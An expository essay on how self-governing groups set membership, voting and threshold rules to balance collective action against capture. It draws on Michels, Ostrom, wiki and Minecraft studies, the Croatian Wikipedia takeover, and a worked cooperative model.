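# Rules for self-governing groups: enough freedom to act together, enough restriction to resist capture

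## Why a self-governing group needs rules that are neither too loose nor too tight

A self-governing group makes, changes and enforces its own rules without relying on an outside authority. Trade unions, housing cooperatives, villages that share a fishery and many online communities work this way, at least in part. Such a group depends on collective action, which means that its members have to contribute to something that benefits everyone, although each of them would gain by leaving the work to the others. Groups usually deal with that temptation by adopting rules about who must contribute, who may take a share and what happens to cheats. But the people who apply the rules gain power that they can use for their own benefit.

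If the rules are loose, the group can act quickly, but a few members can also capture it, taking control of its rules or offices and using them for their own benefit against the common interest. Tight rules, such as high voting thresholds, many required signatures and clauses that nobody may alter, make capture harder, but the group may end up deadlocked, unable to take decisions that most of its members want.

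*Constitutional Choice* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) describes a "dilemma of the rules", in which a self-governing group's rules have to be "sufficiently unrestricted" to allow freedom of collective action and "sufficiently restricted" to resist the "iron law of oligarchy". This law is the claim that a few people end up running every organisation, however democratic it was at first. *Constitutional Choice* is a lecture from a course on self-governing systems by Jeremy Pitt and Asimina Mertzani, engineers at Imperial College London who turn political theories into computer simulations.

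In an earlier, narrower version, *Towards Computational Comparative Politics*, Pitt, Kurka and Ober asked only how free a group should be to rewrite its own rules. They wanted limits loose enough to allow innovation but strict enough to keep out any form of tyranny. The 2024 wording covers every kind of rule, which seems right, since a voting threshold can be too low or too high even in a group that never amends its rules. The worry is much older. *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay from the debate over the proposed constitution of the United States, described the difficulty of first enabling the government to control the governed and then obliging it to control itself. In a small self-governing group, those who govern and those who are governed are the same people, so a member may sit on the committee this year and pay what it demands the next.

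### Agreed, breakable and changeable rules

*Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025) defines a self-governing system as a group of otherwise independent members who pursue private and shared interests under rules they have agreed among themselves. The members may be people, software agents or both.

Members agree on the rules and, unlike the laws of physics, can break them. Anyone can fail to pay a subscription, so a rule has little force until someone watches for breaches and acts on them. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober add that members sometimes have to break a rule, because a breach can show that the rule needs changing. Members can change the rules, which lets the group adapt to new circumstances but also gives a faction the chance to rewrite them in its own favour.

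The definition assumes that members can communicate reliably, but it allows them to differ in values, competence and propensity to cheat. *Introduction to SGMAS* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), the opening lecture of the same course, gives a shorter definition, "the self-determination of social arrangements", and specifies that the people who select, modify and apply the rules must be the people the rules affect. A branch office that follows instructions from headquarters does not qualify, even if headquarters consults it.

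Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources, divided rules into three levels. Operational rules govern daily conduct, collective-choice rules govern how operational rules are made, and constitutional rules settle who may make rules and how that arrangement can change. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Sustainability*, place contributing, taking, monitoring and enforcing at the operational level, policy-making and adjudication at the collective-choice level, and the design of the government itself at the constitutional level.

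*Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes a fishery at Alanya in Turkey, drawing on fieldwork by Fikret Berkes. In the early 1970s, about 100 local fishers competed for the best spots, which led to hostility and occasional violence. Members of the local cooperative developed a system through more than a decade of trial and error. Every September, the fishers draw lots for named fishing sites. Each fisher then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that everyone gets a turn at the good sites as the fish migrate.

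In Alanya, the fishers' daily move is an operational rule, and the yearly procedure in which every fisher endorses the list of sites is a collective-choice rule. The national legislation that gave such cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements" belongs to the constitutional level. Ostrom does not apply these three labels to Alanya in that chapter. The legislation shows that self-government is often a matter of degree, since the state gave the permission, while the fishers wrote and enforced the rules and settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse.

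Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, trace the reason a group needs more than one level to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the theory of control by feedback. Ashby imagined an autopilot that corrects a plane's course by feeding the plane's position back into the controls. If someone has set the autopilot the wrong way round, it pushes the plane further off course and cannot reverse its own setting. Another mechanism above it has to correct the setting, and that mechanism can also go wrong.

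Members of a group can repair a bad rule about contributions as long as the meeting that makes such rules still works. If a faction controls the meeting, the repair has to come from a higher level, so the rules for changing rules are the most valuable thing to capture. Ostrom, whom Lewis and Aligica quote, held that opportunists can take over any institution, but thought correction was more likely in a political system with several centres of power at different scales.

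### Why Michels expected the few to win

The sociologist Robert Michels proposed the iron law of oligarchy in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of the socialist parties and trade unions of his time. These groups were a hard test for his claim because they believed in equality and had tried to write it into their rules.

His argument starts from size. Ten thousand members cannot meet as often as party business requires, and could not hear a speaker if they did, so they appoint delegates. As the delegates' work grows complicated and they become skilled at it, ordinary members, who have jobs to go to, can no longer check what they do. Early English trade unions appointed delegates in rotation or by lot, but stopped as the duties came to require oratory and considerable knowledge.

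Habit also keeps leaders in office. A delegate who has held an office for some time comes to regard it as his property, and he can threaten to resign if anyone challenges him. In 1864, when a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change in its rules, its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the critic. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned after a quarrel with their own rank and file over the general strike, and voters reelected all but three of them. Michels thought most members are glad to let someone else do the work. He estimated that enrolled members made up between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters, that far fewer came to meetings, and that about half a dozen sat on the executive. Michels, who summarized his argument as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," gave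 most weight to the technical indispensability of leaders.

Michels also described groups that saw the danger and adopted tight rules to prevent it. In the early days of the Italian farm workers' movement, the head of a league needed four-fifths of the votes to win election. Before he could negotiate with employers over wages, he needed written authority signed by every member. The accounts were open at all times, partly so that any member could learn bookkeeping and be fit to take over. Michels concluded that democracy of this sort works only on a very small scale. Each of these rules blocks one of the routes to oligarchy that he describes, but they become more burdensome with every new member.

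In its current form, as Pitt, Mertzani and Ober state it, Michels's law is that organisations tend to degenerate into control by a few who run them in their own interest. Michels's own argument does not require leaders to be self-interested. He describes leaders escaping the members' control, and many of them act in good faith. A committee that nobody can remove may serve the members well for years, and capture happens only when it starts using its office for its own ends. By then, the members have already lost the means of stopping it.

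Researchers still dispute how far Michels's law holds, and later studies have found some organisations that fit it and others that don't. Although Michels called it a law, he ended by asking to what degree democracy is possible at a given moment, which leaves room for a group's rules to make a difference.

### Capture by a few, by one and by a majority

Pitt and Mertzani consider autocracy and majoritarian tyranny as well as oligarchy, and match each form of capture with a part of a constitution that should restrain it. Their scheme draws on Demopolis, Ober's thought experiment about a community that wants to live without a master. Pitt and his colleagues have turned the thought experiment into a simulation.

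Capture by a few can happen in two ways. Members may refuse to take on roles, so the same handful carries on by default, or the handful may refuse to give the roles up. The result can look the same from outside, but the two problems need different remedies, because limiting terms of office doesn't help a group if nobody else will stand.

One person often captures a group through a grant of power that looks limited. Pitt and Mertzani illustrate this with a mock statute from the "Republic of Absurdistan". It lets a minister make any regulations the minister considers appropriate, except that the regulations may not raise taxes, apply retrospectively or create certain crimes. But the last clause allows regulations to do anything an act of parliament could do, including modify the statute itself, so the minister can begin by repealing the exceptions.

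A majority captures a group when, for example, 51 of its 100 members vote to take what belongs to the other 49. This can happen even if every vote is free and the count is honest. Michels's reasoning does not cover this case because it concerns leaders and the people they lead. A rule that protects against entrenched leaders can also make majority capture easier. A low voting threshold, for instance, helps ordinary members remove an entrenched committee, but it also lets 51 members take from the rest. There is therefore no single way to make rules "tighter" against every form of capture.

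None of this makes rule by a few people wrong in itself. Following Aristotle, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober ask whose interests the rulers serve as well as how many rulers there are, and they accept that one person or a small group can govern for the common good. But they doubt that it is easy to maintain such a regime with everyone's real consent.

### A cooperative of 100 members

To compare these trade-offs, suppose a cooperative has 100 members who share a pool. In each round, every member has 10 units and decides how many to put in. The cooperative's work triples the pool, and the members divide the result equally among all 100, including those who put in nothing.

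The arithmetic is that of the linear public goods game, a standard model of collective action. In the form that Pitt and Mertzani give, a member's payoff is

U = (a/n) × (the sum of all contributions) + b × (what the member kept back),

where n is the number of members, a is the value that the pool makes of each unit and b is the value of a unit kept at home. The model requires that a be larger than b, so that the group gains from contributions, and that a/n be smaller than b, so that the individual loses by them. Here a is 3, b is 1 and n is 100. A unit in the pool yields 3 units for the group and 0.03 for the member who gave it.

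| What the members do | A contributor gets | A non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 contribute everything | 30 | – |
| 99 contribute, one holds back | 29.7 | 39.7 |
| 34 contribute, 66 hold back | 10.2 | 20.2 |
| One contributes, 99 hold back | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 10 |

A member gains 9.7 by holding back, whatever the others do. If all members reason this way, they each end with 10 instead of the 30 they could have had. The row with 34 contributors is the first in which contributors do better than they would if nobody cooperated, but they can see the 66 other members doing better still.

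Ostrom objected to basing policy on models of this kind because the models treat the constraints as fixed. The users of a pasture or a fishery can often change the constraints they face, unlike prisoners, who cannot change the terms a district attorney sets. The cooperative can add a rule that anyone who holds back pays a fine of 10. The fine is larger than the gain from holding back, so everyone contributes. The members elect a committee of five to collect fines and look after the pool.

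Now let the committee divert a share d of the tripled pool to itself. An ordinary member gets 30(1 − d). If d is a tenth, that is 27. If d is a third, it is 20, while each of the five on the committee takes 220. Ordinary members still have twice what they would have if nobody cooperated, and the advantage disappears only when d reaches two thirds and they are back at 10. Members who see the theft clearly may put up with it for this reason, since a robbed cooperative beats no cooperative over a very wide range. (The model counts only units. Real people may well rebel sooner, out of anger.)

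The ordinary members could replace the committee and keep the cooperative, but that is also a collective action problem. With d at a third, removing the committee would bring each of the 95 ordinary members 10 units a round, 950 in all. If the campaign costs its organiser 12 units, she loses 2 units in that round. She would recover the money in the next round, but she would gain more if somebody else organised the campaign.

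The more productive cooperation is, the more room there is for capture. If the pool multiplies contributions by m, the committee can take up to 1 − 1/m of the pool before members would be as well off without it. That share is a third when m is 1.5, two thirds when m is 3, and four fifths when m is 5. Michels observed that the rank and file's control weakens as an organisation's treasury fills, which he attributed to members no longer being able to follow the business. In the cooperative, their control could weaken even if they follow the business perfectly well.

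Even the limit of two thirds holds only if members can leave the whole arrangement. If they cannot, and the committee keeps collecting the fine of 10, contributing remains each member's best choice for any d below 1, because holding back saves 10 units but incurs 10 in fines. The rule that solved the free-rider problem would then let the committee take nearly everything.

The majority can do the same. If 51 members vote to share the pool among themselves, each gets 58.8 and the other 49 get nothing. If the 49 then stop paying in, the pool falls to 1,530 and the 51 get 30 each, the same as under honest cooperation, so their whole gain comes from members whom the rules compel to contribute.

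Rules can also be too tight. Suppose the cooperative borrows the Italian league's device and requires all 100 members to sign before each round can start. No committee could then divert anything without its victims' consent. But if each member independently signs in 99 rounds out of 100, all of them sign in only about 37 per cent of rounds, and in the rest everybody keeps 10 units. The average is 17.3 units a round, which is what a member would get under a committee that steals about 42 per cent of the pool. If the rule required only 90 signatures, missing signatures would almost never stop a round, but ten members could be bound by terms they had refused.

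The founders of such a cooperative would have to decide who may join and what members may do, since a group that admits anyone who asks could let in a bloc of new members just in time for a vote. They would also have to decide how many votes a decision needs, which rules members can change later and how, and how committee members are chosen, checked and removed. If votes go with shares or tokens that anyone can buy, the founders may want delays, vetoes or a right to leave with one's share, so that a purchased majority cannot quickly empty the pool. They could test the whole set of rules in a simulation before adopting it. If some members are software agents, the founders would also have to decide whether those agents may write rules and vote on them.

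## Deciding who may join and what members may do

A group can restrict newcomers at three points. Entry rules determine who becomes a member, for instance by requiring a fee, a sponsor or a registered account. Other rules limit what members may do, and voting rules determine whose votes count. A group can be strict at one point and loose at another, though people tend to treat all three as a single question of how "open" the group should be. For example, a club can let anyone attend its meetings but reserve the vote for people who have been members for a year.

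Most of the measurements come from wikis, which are websites whose readers can create and edit the pages. Hundreds of thousands of wikis run on similar software, but their communities have chosen different degrees of openness. The software records every edit, so researchers can see who arrived, what they wrote and whether anybody removed it.

### What a wiki loses by requiring accounts

Wikipedia has always welcomed edits from unregistered users. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports that they account for as much as 97 per cent of the site's vandalism, and members have repeatedly proposed making accounts compulsory. An account is free and needs no real name, so one might expect the requirement to deter vandals and hardly anyone else.

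Hill and Shaw tested this on 136 wikis at Wikia, which hosts wikis on popular culture, games and many other subjects. Each wiki had allowed unregistered editing and then suddenly began to require accounts. The researchers compared contributions immediately before and after the change. A wiki's popularity may drift over a year but is unlikely to jump on the day the log-in rule changes, so they could attribute a sudden drop to the rule. They treated edits as low quality if other people later removed them.

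The requirement kept out a large part of the bad edits, and slightly more people created accounts. But most of the edits the wikis lost were good. People who already had accounts also contributed less, apparently because they had been correcting or building on unregistered visitors' edits. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a summary of studies on unregistered editing, estimates the loss of good contributions at 20 to 40 per cent. That figure comes from a talk Hill and Shaw gave in 2015, five years before they published the study, so it is only a rough guide.

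A rule aimed at vandals can mostly stop other people, because good edits far outnumber bad ones. Suppose a wiki receives 900 good edits and 100 bad ones a week, and a new account rule stops 270 of the good and 80 of the bad. The share of bad edits falls from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. An administrator who looks at what still comes in will conclude that the rule has worked, since nobody can see the 270 good edits that people didn't make.

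Optional registration can also reduce contributions. The same summary describes an experiment that invited people to register before they edited but let them decline. New registrations rose by 200 per cent, but overall productivity fell by 25 per cent because fewer people finished their edits. When the designers made it clearer that people could carry on without an account, productivity still fell by 15 per cent.

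These results apply best to groups that make something nobody can use up, such as an encyclopedia, where an extra contributor takes nothing away from readers. A fishery has a reason to limit entry that a wiki does not, because an extra boat at Alanya takes fish that another boat would have caught. The wiki studies therefore probably overstate what a fishery or a housing cooperative would lose by being selective.

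### Newcomers whose work other members undo

A group can let anyone join and still be hard on newcomers once they start to act. English Wikipedia grew to 56,400 active editors by March 2007 and then began to shrink. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether established members' treatment of newcomers had contributed to the decline.

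They first had to rule out that later newcomers were simply worse. They drew 100 newcomers at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011 and rated each person's first editing session with the help of volunteers. The raters could not see the dates, so they could not favour the early years. The share of newcomers who were at least trying to help fell from 92.2 per cent in early 2005 to 79.8 per cent in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. The quality of newcomers had therefore stopped falling about a year before the number of editors began to fall.

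In the first half of 2006, other editors undid the work of 6.1 per cent of these well-meaning newcomers in their first session. A year later the figure was 18.2 per cent. Over the same period, the share still editing at least two months after their first session fell from 25.6 to 11.7 per cent, and it did not recover.

Halfaker and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, well-meaning newcomers were less likely to stay if someone undid their edits. But the increase in undone edits cannot explain most of the drop in retention. About 12 more newcomers in every 100 had an edit undone in 2007 than in 2006. Even if all 12 left as a result, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, the share who stayed would have fallen by only 3 percentage points, whereas it fell by 14. These figures leave out the newcomers' articles that established editors deleted, and in the statistical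 model retention also fell over the years for reasons that neither kind of rejection explains. Halfaker and colleagues blamed the community's reaction only "in part".

Some of the remaining loss may come from how editors rejected the work. By custom, a Wikipedia editor who removes someone's edit should answer if that person asks about it on the article's discussion page. In 2010, editors who removed work by hand answered 56 per cent of such questions from newcomers, while those who used Huggle, a program that queues suspicious edits and lets its user reject each one with a click, answered 7 per cent. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool. Huggle saves the volunteers who fight vandalism a great deal of work, but an honest beginner who has misunderstood a rule may never find out what it was.

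Newcomers also found it harder to change the rules they were breaking. In 2005, Wikipedians proposed 217 new policies or guidelines and adopted 27. The next year they proposed 348 and adopted 24, and by 2011 the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Newer editors were also more likely than longer-standing ones to have their changes to existing policy pages undone. Restricting what members may do can in this way limit their ability to make rules, even if they keep their votes.

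Wikipedia is so unusual that these patterns might be peculiar to it. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated much of the analysis on 740 of the largest wikis at Wikia. The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined, though a later account of the team's work, from the University of Washington (2025), puts the turn at five to seven years. As a wiki aged, newcomers became less likely to stay and policy pages became harder to change. Newcomers whose edits were undone were less likely to stay than others. The wikis had started in different years but declined at similar ages, so the rise of Facebook or smartphones could not explain the pattern.

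The replication does not settle whether rejection drives the decline. Members of these wikis rejected newcomers far less often than Wikipedians did. The rejection rate rose in a wiki's first year, stayed level, and began to rise again in the fourth year, about when the number of active editors tended to fall. That timing fits the idea that rejection drives editors away, but the decline could also have caused the rejection, or something else could have caused both. TeBlunthuis and his co-authors did not separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals, and they warned against drawing causal conclusions. They added in a blog post on the paper, the Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), that no existing research, including their own, satisfactorily explained the pattern. A rule-writer can conclude from these studies that rough treatment drives away some people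 worth keeping, but not that gentler treatment would keep a group growing.

### Larger communities adopt more rules

Frey and Sumner (2018), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, studied why successful groups keep adding restrictions despite their serious drawbacks. They looked at Minecraft, a video game in which players build things in a shared world. Amateurs run most of the servers that host these worlds. Each server starts with almost no rules, and its administrator adds them by installing small programs. One program gives players private storage that others cannot steal from, another limits the size of the world to save disk space, and a third keeps a public history of every object, which makes vandals easier to catch.

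Frey and Sumner contacted 370,000 servers several times a day over two years and kept the 5,216 that had survived at least a month and reported enough about their rules. They measured success by the size of a server's core group, the players who came back at least once a week for four weeks. Only 35 per cent of administrators ever attracted a core group beyond themselves, and fewer than 5 per cent had a core group of more than four.

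Administrators who planned for more players installed more rules. They relied more on rules against bad behaviour, rules protecting the machine's memory and bandwidth, and rules giving the administrator more power. Frey and Sumner found that large servers with more rules also tended to have larger core groups, but they found no clear relation between the number of rules and success on small servers. This fits Ashby's argument that a controller needs as many responses as there are kinds of trouble, since a server for six friends faces few kinds of trouble.

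The evidence is correlational, as Frey and Sumner acknowledge, and administrators may put more effort into writing rules for servers that are already popular. These servers are also not fully self-governing, since an administrator makes the rules alone and players who dislike them go elsewhere. Strong administrators did no visible harm, and Frey and Sumner think this is because players had many rival servers to choose from and would soon leave a tyrant. The finding is therefore a poor guide for groups whose members cannot easily leave.

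### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

The editors of Croatian Wikipedia could leave, but they had nowhere comparable to go. What linguists regard as one language with several national standards has four Wikipedias: Serbo-Croatian, Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Between 2017 and 2020, for example, it described Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration and extermination camp run by Croatian fascists, as a "collection and labor camp".

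*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs how this happened from 15 interviews with Croatian and Serbian editors and with people who work across Wikipedia's editions. Each edition writes its own policies and chooses its own administrators, who can block other users. Each also has "bureaucrats", who appoint administrators, and may have "checkusers", who can see technical data about accounts and so detect one person posing as several.

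The founders of the Croatian edition gradually left between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was practically the only active bureaucrat, and newcomers could rise only through personal ties to his circle. Another administrator built a following, set up private channels on Discord and Telegram, and put friends into administrator posts. He also secured the appointment of two checkusers, which gave the group control of both appointments and the means of detecting fraud in them. One of the checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear himself.

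The group kept control partly by blocking critics. The edition had no written policy on when an administrator could block someone, and its page on administrators did not explain how to remove one. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias, citing a policy against hate speech. Others deleted new editors' work on gay and transgender subjects, citing faults of language or style. The group also commonly used fake accounts to rig elections for administrator. Its members made decisions in private chats and then took the same position on the site, so ordinary editors had no real discussion to join. Many gave up and left, so fewer people remained to oppose the group in later votes.

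Some editors moved to the Serbo-Croatian edition, which one interviewee called a project for "refugees". They lost most of their readers by moving, because search engines favour the national editions and few Croatian readers ever saw the Serbo-Croatian one. This was a greater loss than that of a Minecraft player who changes servers and leaves some buildings behind.

Opponents took their complaints outside the Croatian edition, to public discussions on the website for matters that concern all Wikipedia editions. The regional press also covered the case. In 2018, for example, Balkan Insight described how the edition played down the crimes of Croatia's wartime fascist regime. By 2020, largely through the efforts of volunteer editors, many of the administrators had lost their posts, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that supports Wikipedia,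 published an assessment that called the affair "project capture" and said it had exposed a weakness in Wikipedia's model of self-government. The removal took most of a decade even though opponents could complain to a larger body with its own rules and officers, which members of an isolated cooperative could not do.

### Why the other editions escaped

The Foundation blamed the capture partly on the decision to split the language into national editions, each of which attracted nationalists. Kharazian and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions came from the same split and nobody captured them in the same way.

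Kharazian and colleagues consider the Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions less attractive targets. The Bosnian edition had about a quarter as many readers as the Croatian one, and the Serbo-Croatian edition had no national story to fight over. But the Serbian edition had as many readers as the Croatian and just as much nationalist feeling, so they looked for an explanation in its rules.

Serbian Wikipedia gave out power early and freely. One of its founders recalled that anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two became a bureaucrat. Editors remembered the result as an even mix of liberals and right-wingers who kept one another in check. The community also wrote down what administrators could do, when they could block people, and how it could dismiss them. To vote in elections for administrator, people needed an account that had been active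 for at least three months and a certain number of recent edits, which made it harder to win with fake accounts. Serbian editors also set up a formal association, Wikimedia Serbia, which brought in new people and made it more likely that outsiders would notice a takeover.

An organised faction could easily have met the requirement of a month's editing to become an administrator. The rule probably did no harm because the edition was young and did not yet have much of an audience to capture. By the time the audience came, people of different views already held the posts. The same rule would be much riskier in a group that was already valuable, so a group may do better to distribute offices widely while they are worth little.

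The comparison has weaknesses. It rests on two main cases and on interviews from 2022, after the outcome was known, and the account of how early appointments differed comes largely from a founder of the Serbian edition. Serbian also has more native speakers than Croatian, about 7.3 million against 4.9 million, and therefore more potential editors. The Croatian edition's lack of rules may also have been a result of capture as well as a cause, because administrators who blocked people at will had good reason not to write a blocking policy. There is better evidence that, once the group was in charge, the lack of written limits left editors with no agreed procedure for removing an administrator who abused the post. The new administrators had added basic rules on their own conduct by July 2022, but they were still discussing a blocking policy that October.

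Strangers could edit Croatian Wikipedia, but they could not be promoted without the approval of the administrators in charge. Stricter entry rules would not have helped, because the same administrators would have decided whom to let in.

### Making newcomers wait before they vote

The Serbian three-month condition restricts voting but not joining or editing. Such a rule can stop organised newcomers from outvoting existing members as soon as they join. If only 40 of the cooperative's 100 members usually vote and there is no waiting period, 41 newcomers who all vote can win even if all 40 regular voters oppose them, although the newcomers make up only 29 per cent of the enlarged membership.

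If all 141 members pay in 10 units, the tripled pool comes to 4,230. An equal division gives everyone 30, but the 41 newcomers could vote themselves about 103 each. The scheme depends on surprise, because if two of the 60 members who normally stay at home came and voted against it, the newcomers would lose by 42 to 41.

A waiting period gives the others time to notice. Waiting does little to deter the newcomers, because a member who contributes 10 units gets 30 back, so they profit from membership like everyone else in the meantime. But they do have to stay together. Suppose they lose 5 per cent of their people each round, as some get bored or change their minds, while 3 per cent of ordinary members leave each round and the same number of honest newcomers replace them. Suppose also that 40 per cent of those entitled to vote do so.

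| Rounds before a newcomer may vote | Ordinary members without a vote | Recruits a bloc needs to outvote the usual voters | Votes that carry an ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41 | 21 |
| 3 | 9 | 44 | 19 |
| 6 | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| 12 | 31 | 54 | 15 |
| 24 | 52 | 69 | 10 |

With a wait of 12 rounds, the original 41 would shrink to about 22 before they could vote, and would lose to the 28 ordinary members who usually turn out. But lengthening the wait adds protection slowly, because it also shrinks the electorate that the bloc has to beat. If the bloc lost people no faster than the cooperative did, it would need 41 or 42 recruits however long the wait, and the rule would help only by giving warning. One person with 41 fake accounts would lose none of them during the wait, which is presumably why the Serbian edition requires recent edits as well as an old account.

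This protection burdens honest newcomers. With a wait of 12 rounds, 31 of the 100 ordinary members contribute to the pool and obey the rules without any say in them. This falls short of Pitt and Mertzani's condition that the people affected by the rules should choose them. The wait also makes capture from inside easier, because 15 votes can carry an ordinary decision instead of 21. Those 15 voters could decide that members without a vote must pay double. With a wait of 24 rounds, more than half the members have no vote and ten people can run the cooperative.

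The founders could make the wait a stronger deterrent by withholding a newcomer's share of the pool until the wait ends. Twelve rounds would then cost each member of the bloc 120 units. An honest newcomer would lose the same amount and need six more rounds as a full member to earn it back. Someone unsure of staying that long would be wise not to join.

The effect of a delay on honest people also depends on how long they stay. On English Wikipedia in early 2007, only about one well-meaning newcomer in eight was still editing after two months, so most would have left before a three-month wait was over. Many of them may never have wanted to vote. But letting casual helpers vote is one way to turn them into committed members, and a group that makes them wait loses that chance with those who leave early. The cooperative could limit this loss by requiring the wait only for votes on the committee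 and the division of the pool, and letting newcomers vote on everything else from their first round.

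## Setting the number of votes a decision needs

Once a group has settled who may vote, it must decide how many voters have to agree before a decision binds everyone. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known account of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they modeled which threshold a self-interested person would want before knowing what the group would later vote on.

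Such a person may be harmed by other members' decisions, and reaching agreement with them takes time and effort. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a town in which any resident may order repairs to his own street at the taxpayers' expense. Each resident gets most of the benefit of the repairs he orders and pays a small part of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. If two residents have to agree, fewer orders go through, and if all have to agree, nobody can harm anyone else, because the victim can refuse.

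The cost of reaching agreement rises with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity. If any 60 of 100 members are enough, the others can pass over someone who asks too much for his vote. If all 100 must agree, nobody can be replaced, so each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the decision. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group this cost might approach infinity, since it includes all the good bargains that members fail to make.

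The best threshold is the one that makes the sum of the two costs as small as possible. Let p be the share of members who must agree, and suppose that the expected harm is 100(1 − p)² and the cost of bargaining 60p². (Both curves are invented.) The sum is lowest at the point where a slightly higher threshold saves exactly as much harm as it adds in bargaining:

200(1 − p) = 120p, which gives p = 0.625.

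In the cooperative of 100 members, that means 63 votes. The best threshold rises if the members find it easier to negotiate. For example, if the cost of bargaining falls to 20p², the condition becomes 200(1 − p) = 40p, and the best p is about 0.83, or 84 votes.

| Share who must agree | Harm from others' decisions | Total with costly bargaining | Total with cheap bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 24.0 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
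| 62.5% | 14.1 | 37.5 | 21.9 |
| 66.7% | 11.1 | 37.8 | 20.0 |
| 83.3% | 2.8 | 44.4 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 0 | 60.0 | 20.0 |

When bargaining is costly, the total is nearly the same at any threshold from a bare majority to two thirds, so founders who can only guess at the curves lose little by choosing any of them. The last row probably makes unanimity look better than it is, because these curves leave out the sharp rise in hold-outs that Buchanan and Tullock expected.

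A group can set different thresholds for different decisions. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and to accept less for routine business. The cooperative might require 84 votes to change how it divides the pool and 51 to fix the date of a meeting. The cooperative could also reduce the harm a decision can do. If a rule that every member gets an equal share lowered the harm curve to 60(1 − p)², the best threshold would fall to one half, even with costly bargaining.

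One half is not a special threshold in this model. A lower threshold is awkward, though, because two opposing groups could each pass their own motion. Sometimes this is harmless, as when the United States Supreme Court agrees to hear a case if four of its nine justices want to, since hearing one case does not stop it from hearing another.

### When a simple majority is best

Douglas Rae, a political scientist at Yale, found conditions under which one half does stand out. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) counted a member as disappointed when a proposal she supports fails or one she opposes passes. He assumed that members vote independently, that each is as likely to vote for a proposal as against it, and that every disappointment matters equally. Under these assumptions, a simple majority gives the average member the fewest disappointments. Taylor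 (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

One can see why by asking when a member's own vote makes a difference. If a proposal needs k votes, hers matters only when exactly k − 1 of the others vote in favour. In that case she is certain to get her way. In every other case the result does not depend on her, and it matches her wishes half the time. Her chance of getting her way is therefore

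½ + ½ × (the chance that exactly k − 1 of the others vote in favour).

If each of the others is as likely to vote yes as no, the most likely number of yes votes among them is about half, so her vote decides the outcome most often when the threshold is in the middle. In a committee of five, she gets her way about 69 per cent of the time when three votes are enough, 63 per cent when four are required and 53 per cent under unanimity. In the cooperative, her chance is about 54 per cent with a threshold of 51. With a threshold of 67, it is almost exactly 50 per cent, because members who vote at random would hardly ever pass anything.

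Real members do not vote at random. If the same 51 people always vote together, the other 49 lose every time, even though the average member does well. The assumption that members mind an unwanted change and an unwanted delay equally matters just as much. Rae noted that a conservative would probably mind the unwanted change more.

Suppose that getting an unwanted change is w times as bad as missing a wanted one, and that f of the 100 members support a proposal. Rejecting it disappoints f people, while passing it disappoints 100 − f people w times as much. Passing does less harm overall if f is greater than w(100 − f), so the best threshold is w/(1 + w) of the members. That is one half if w is 1, two thirds if w is 2, and three quarters if w is 3. Unanimity makes sense only if w is at least 99. This calculation does not require members to vote independently, but it adds up gains and losses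 across the group, so the resulting threshold can still allow decisions that harm the same few people again and again.

The two theories are closer than they look. Rae pointed out that Buchanan and Tullock also expected a simple majority to be about the least burdensome rule in circumstances much like those he assumed. The theories differ mostly on whether members have more to fear from what the group does or from what it fails to do.

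### Who benefits when nothing changes

Critics of high thresholds argue that they protect whoever profits from the present arrangements, who may not be a vulnerable minority. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, held that no rule can give everyone a right of consent, because leaving things as they are is also a decision, and some members may oppose it. He remarked that a rule of unanimity would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child. Ten years earlier, in *Political Argument*, the British philosopher Brian Barry had argued that people can also use a veto to extract payment, blocking a project they have no objection to until the others pay them.

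A high threshold can help a thief, as in the case of the cooperative's dishonest committee. Suppose its five members again take a third of the pool, or 1,000 units. If a motion to stop them needs 67 votes, they can defeat it with 29 allies. Each ally will cooperate for slightly more than the 10 units he loses by the theft, so the committee spends about 290 units and keeps the rest. If the motion needed only 51 votes, the committee would need 45 allies, at a cost of about 450 units, and if it needed a unanimous vote, the committee could defeat it without any allies.

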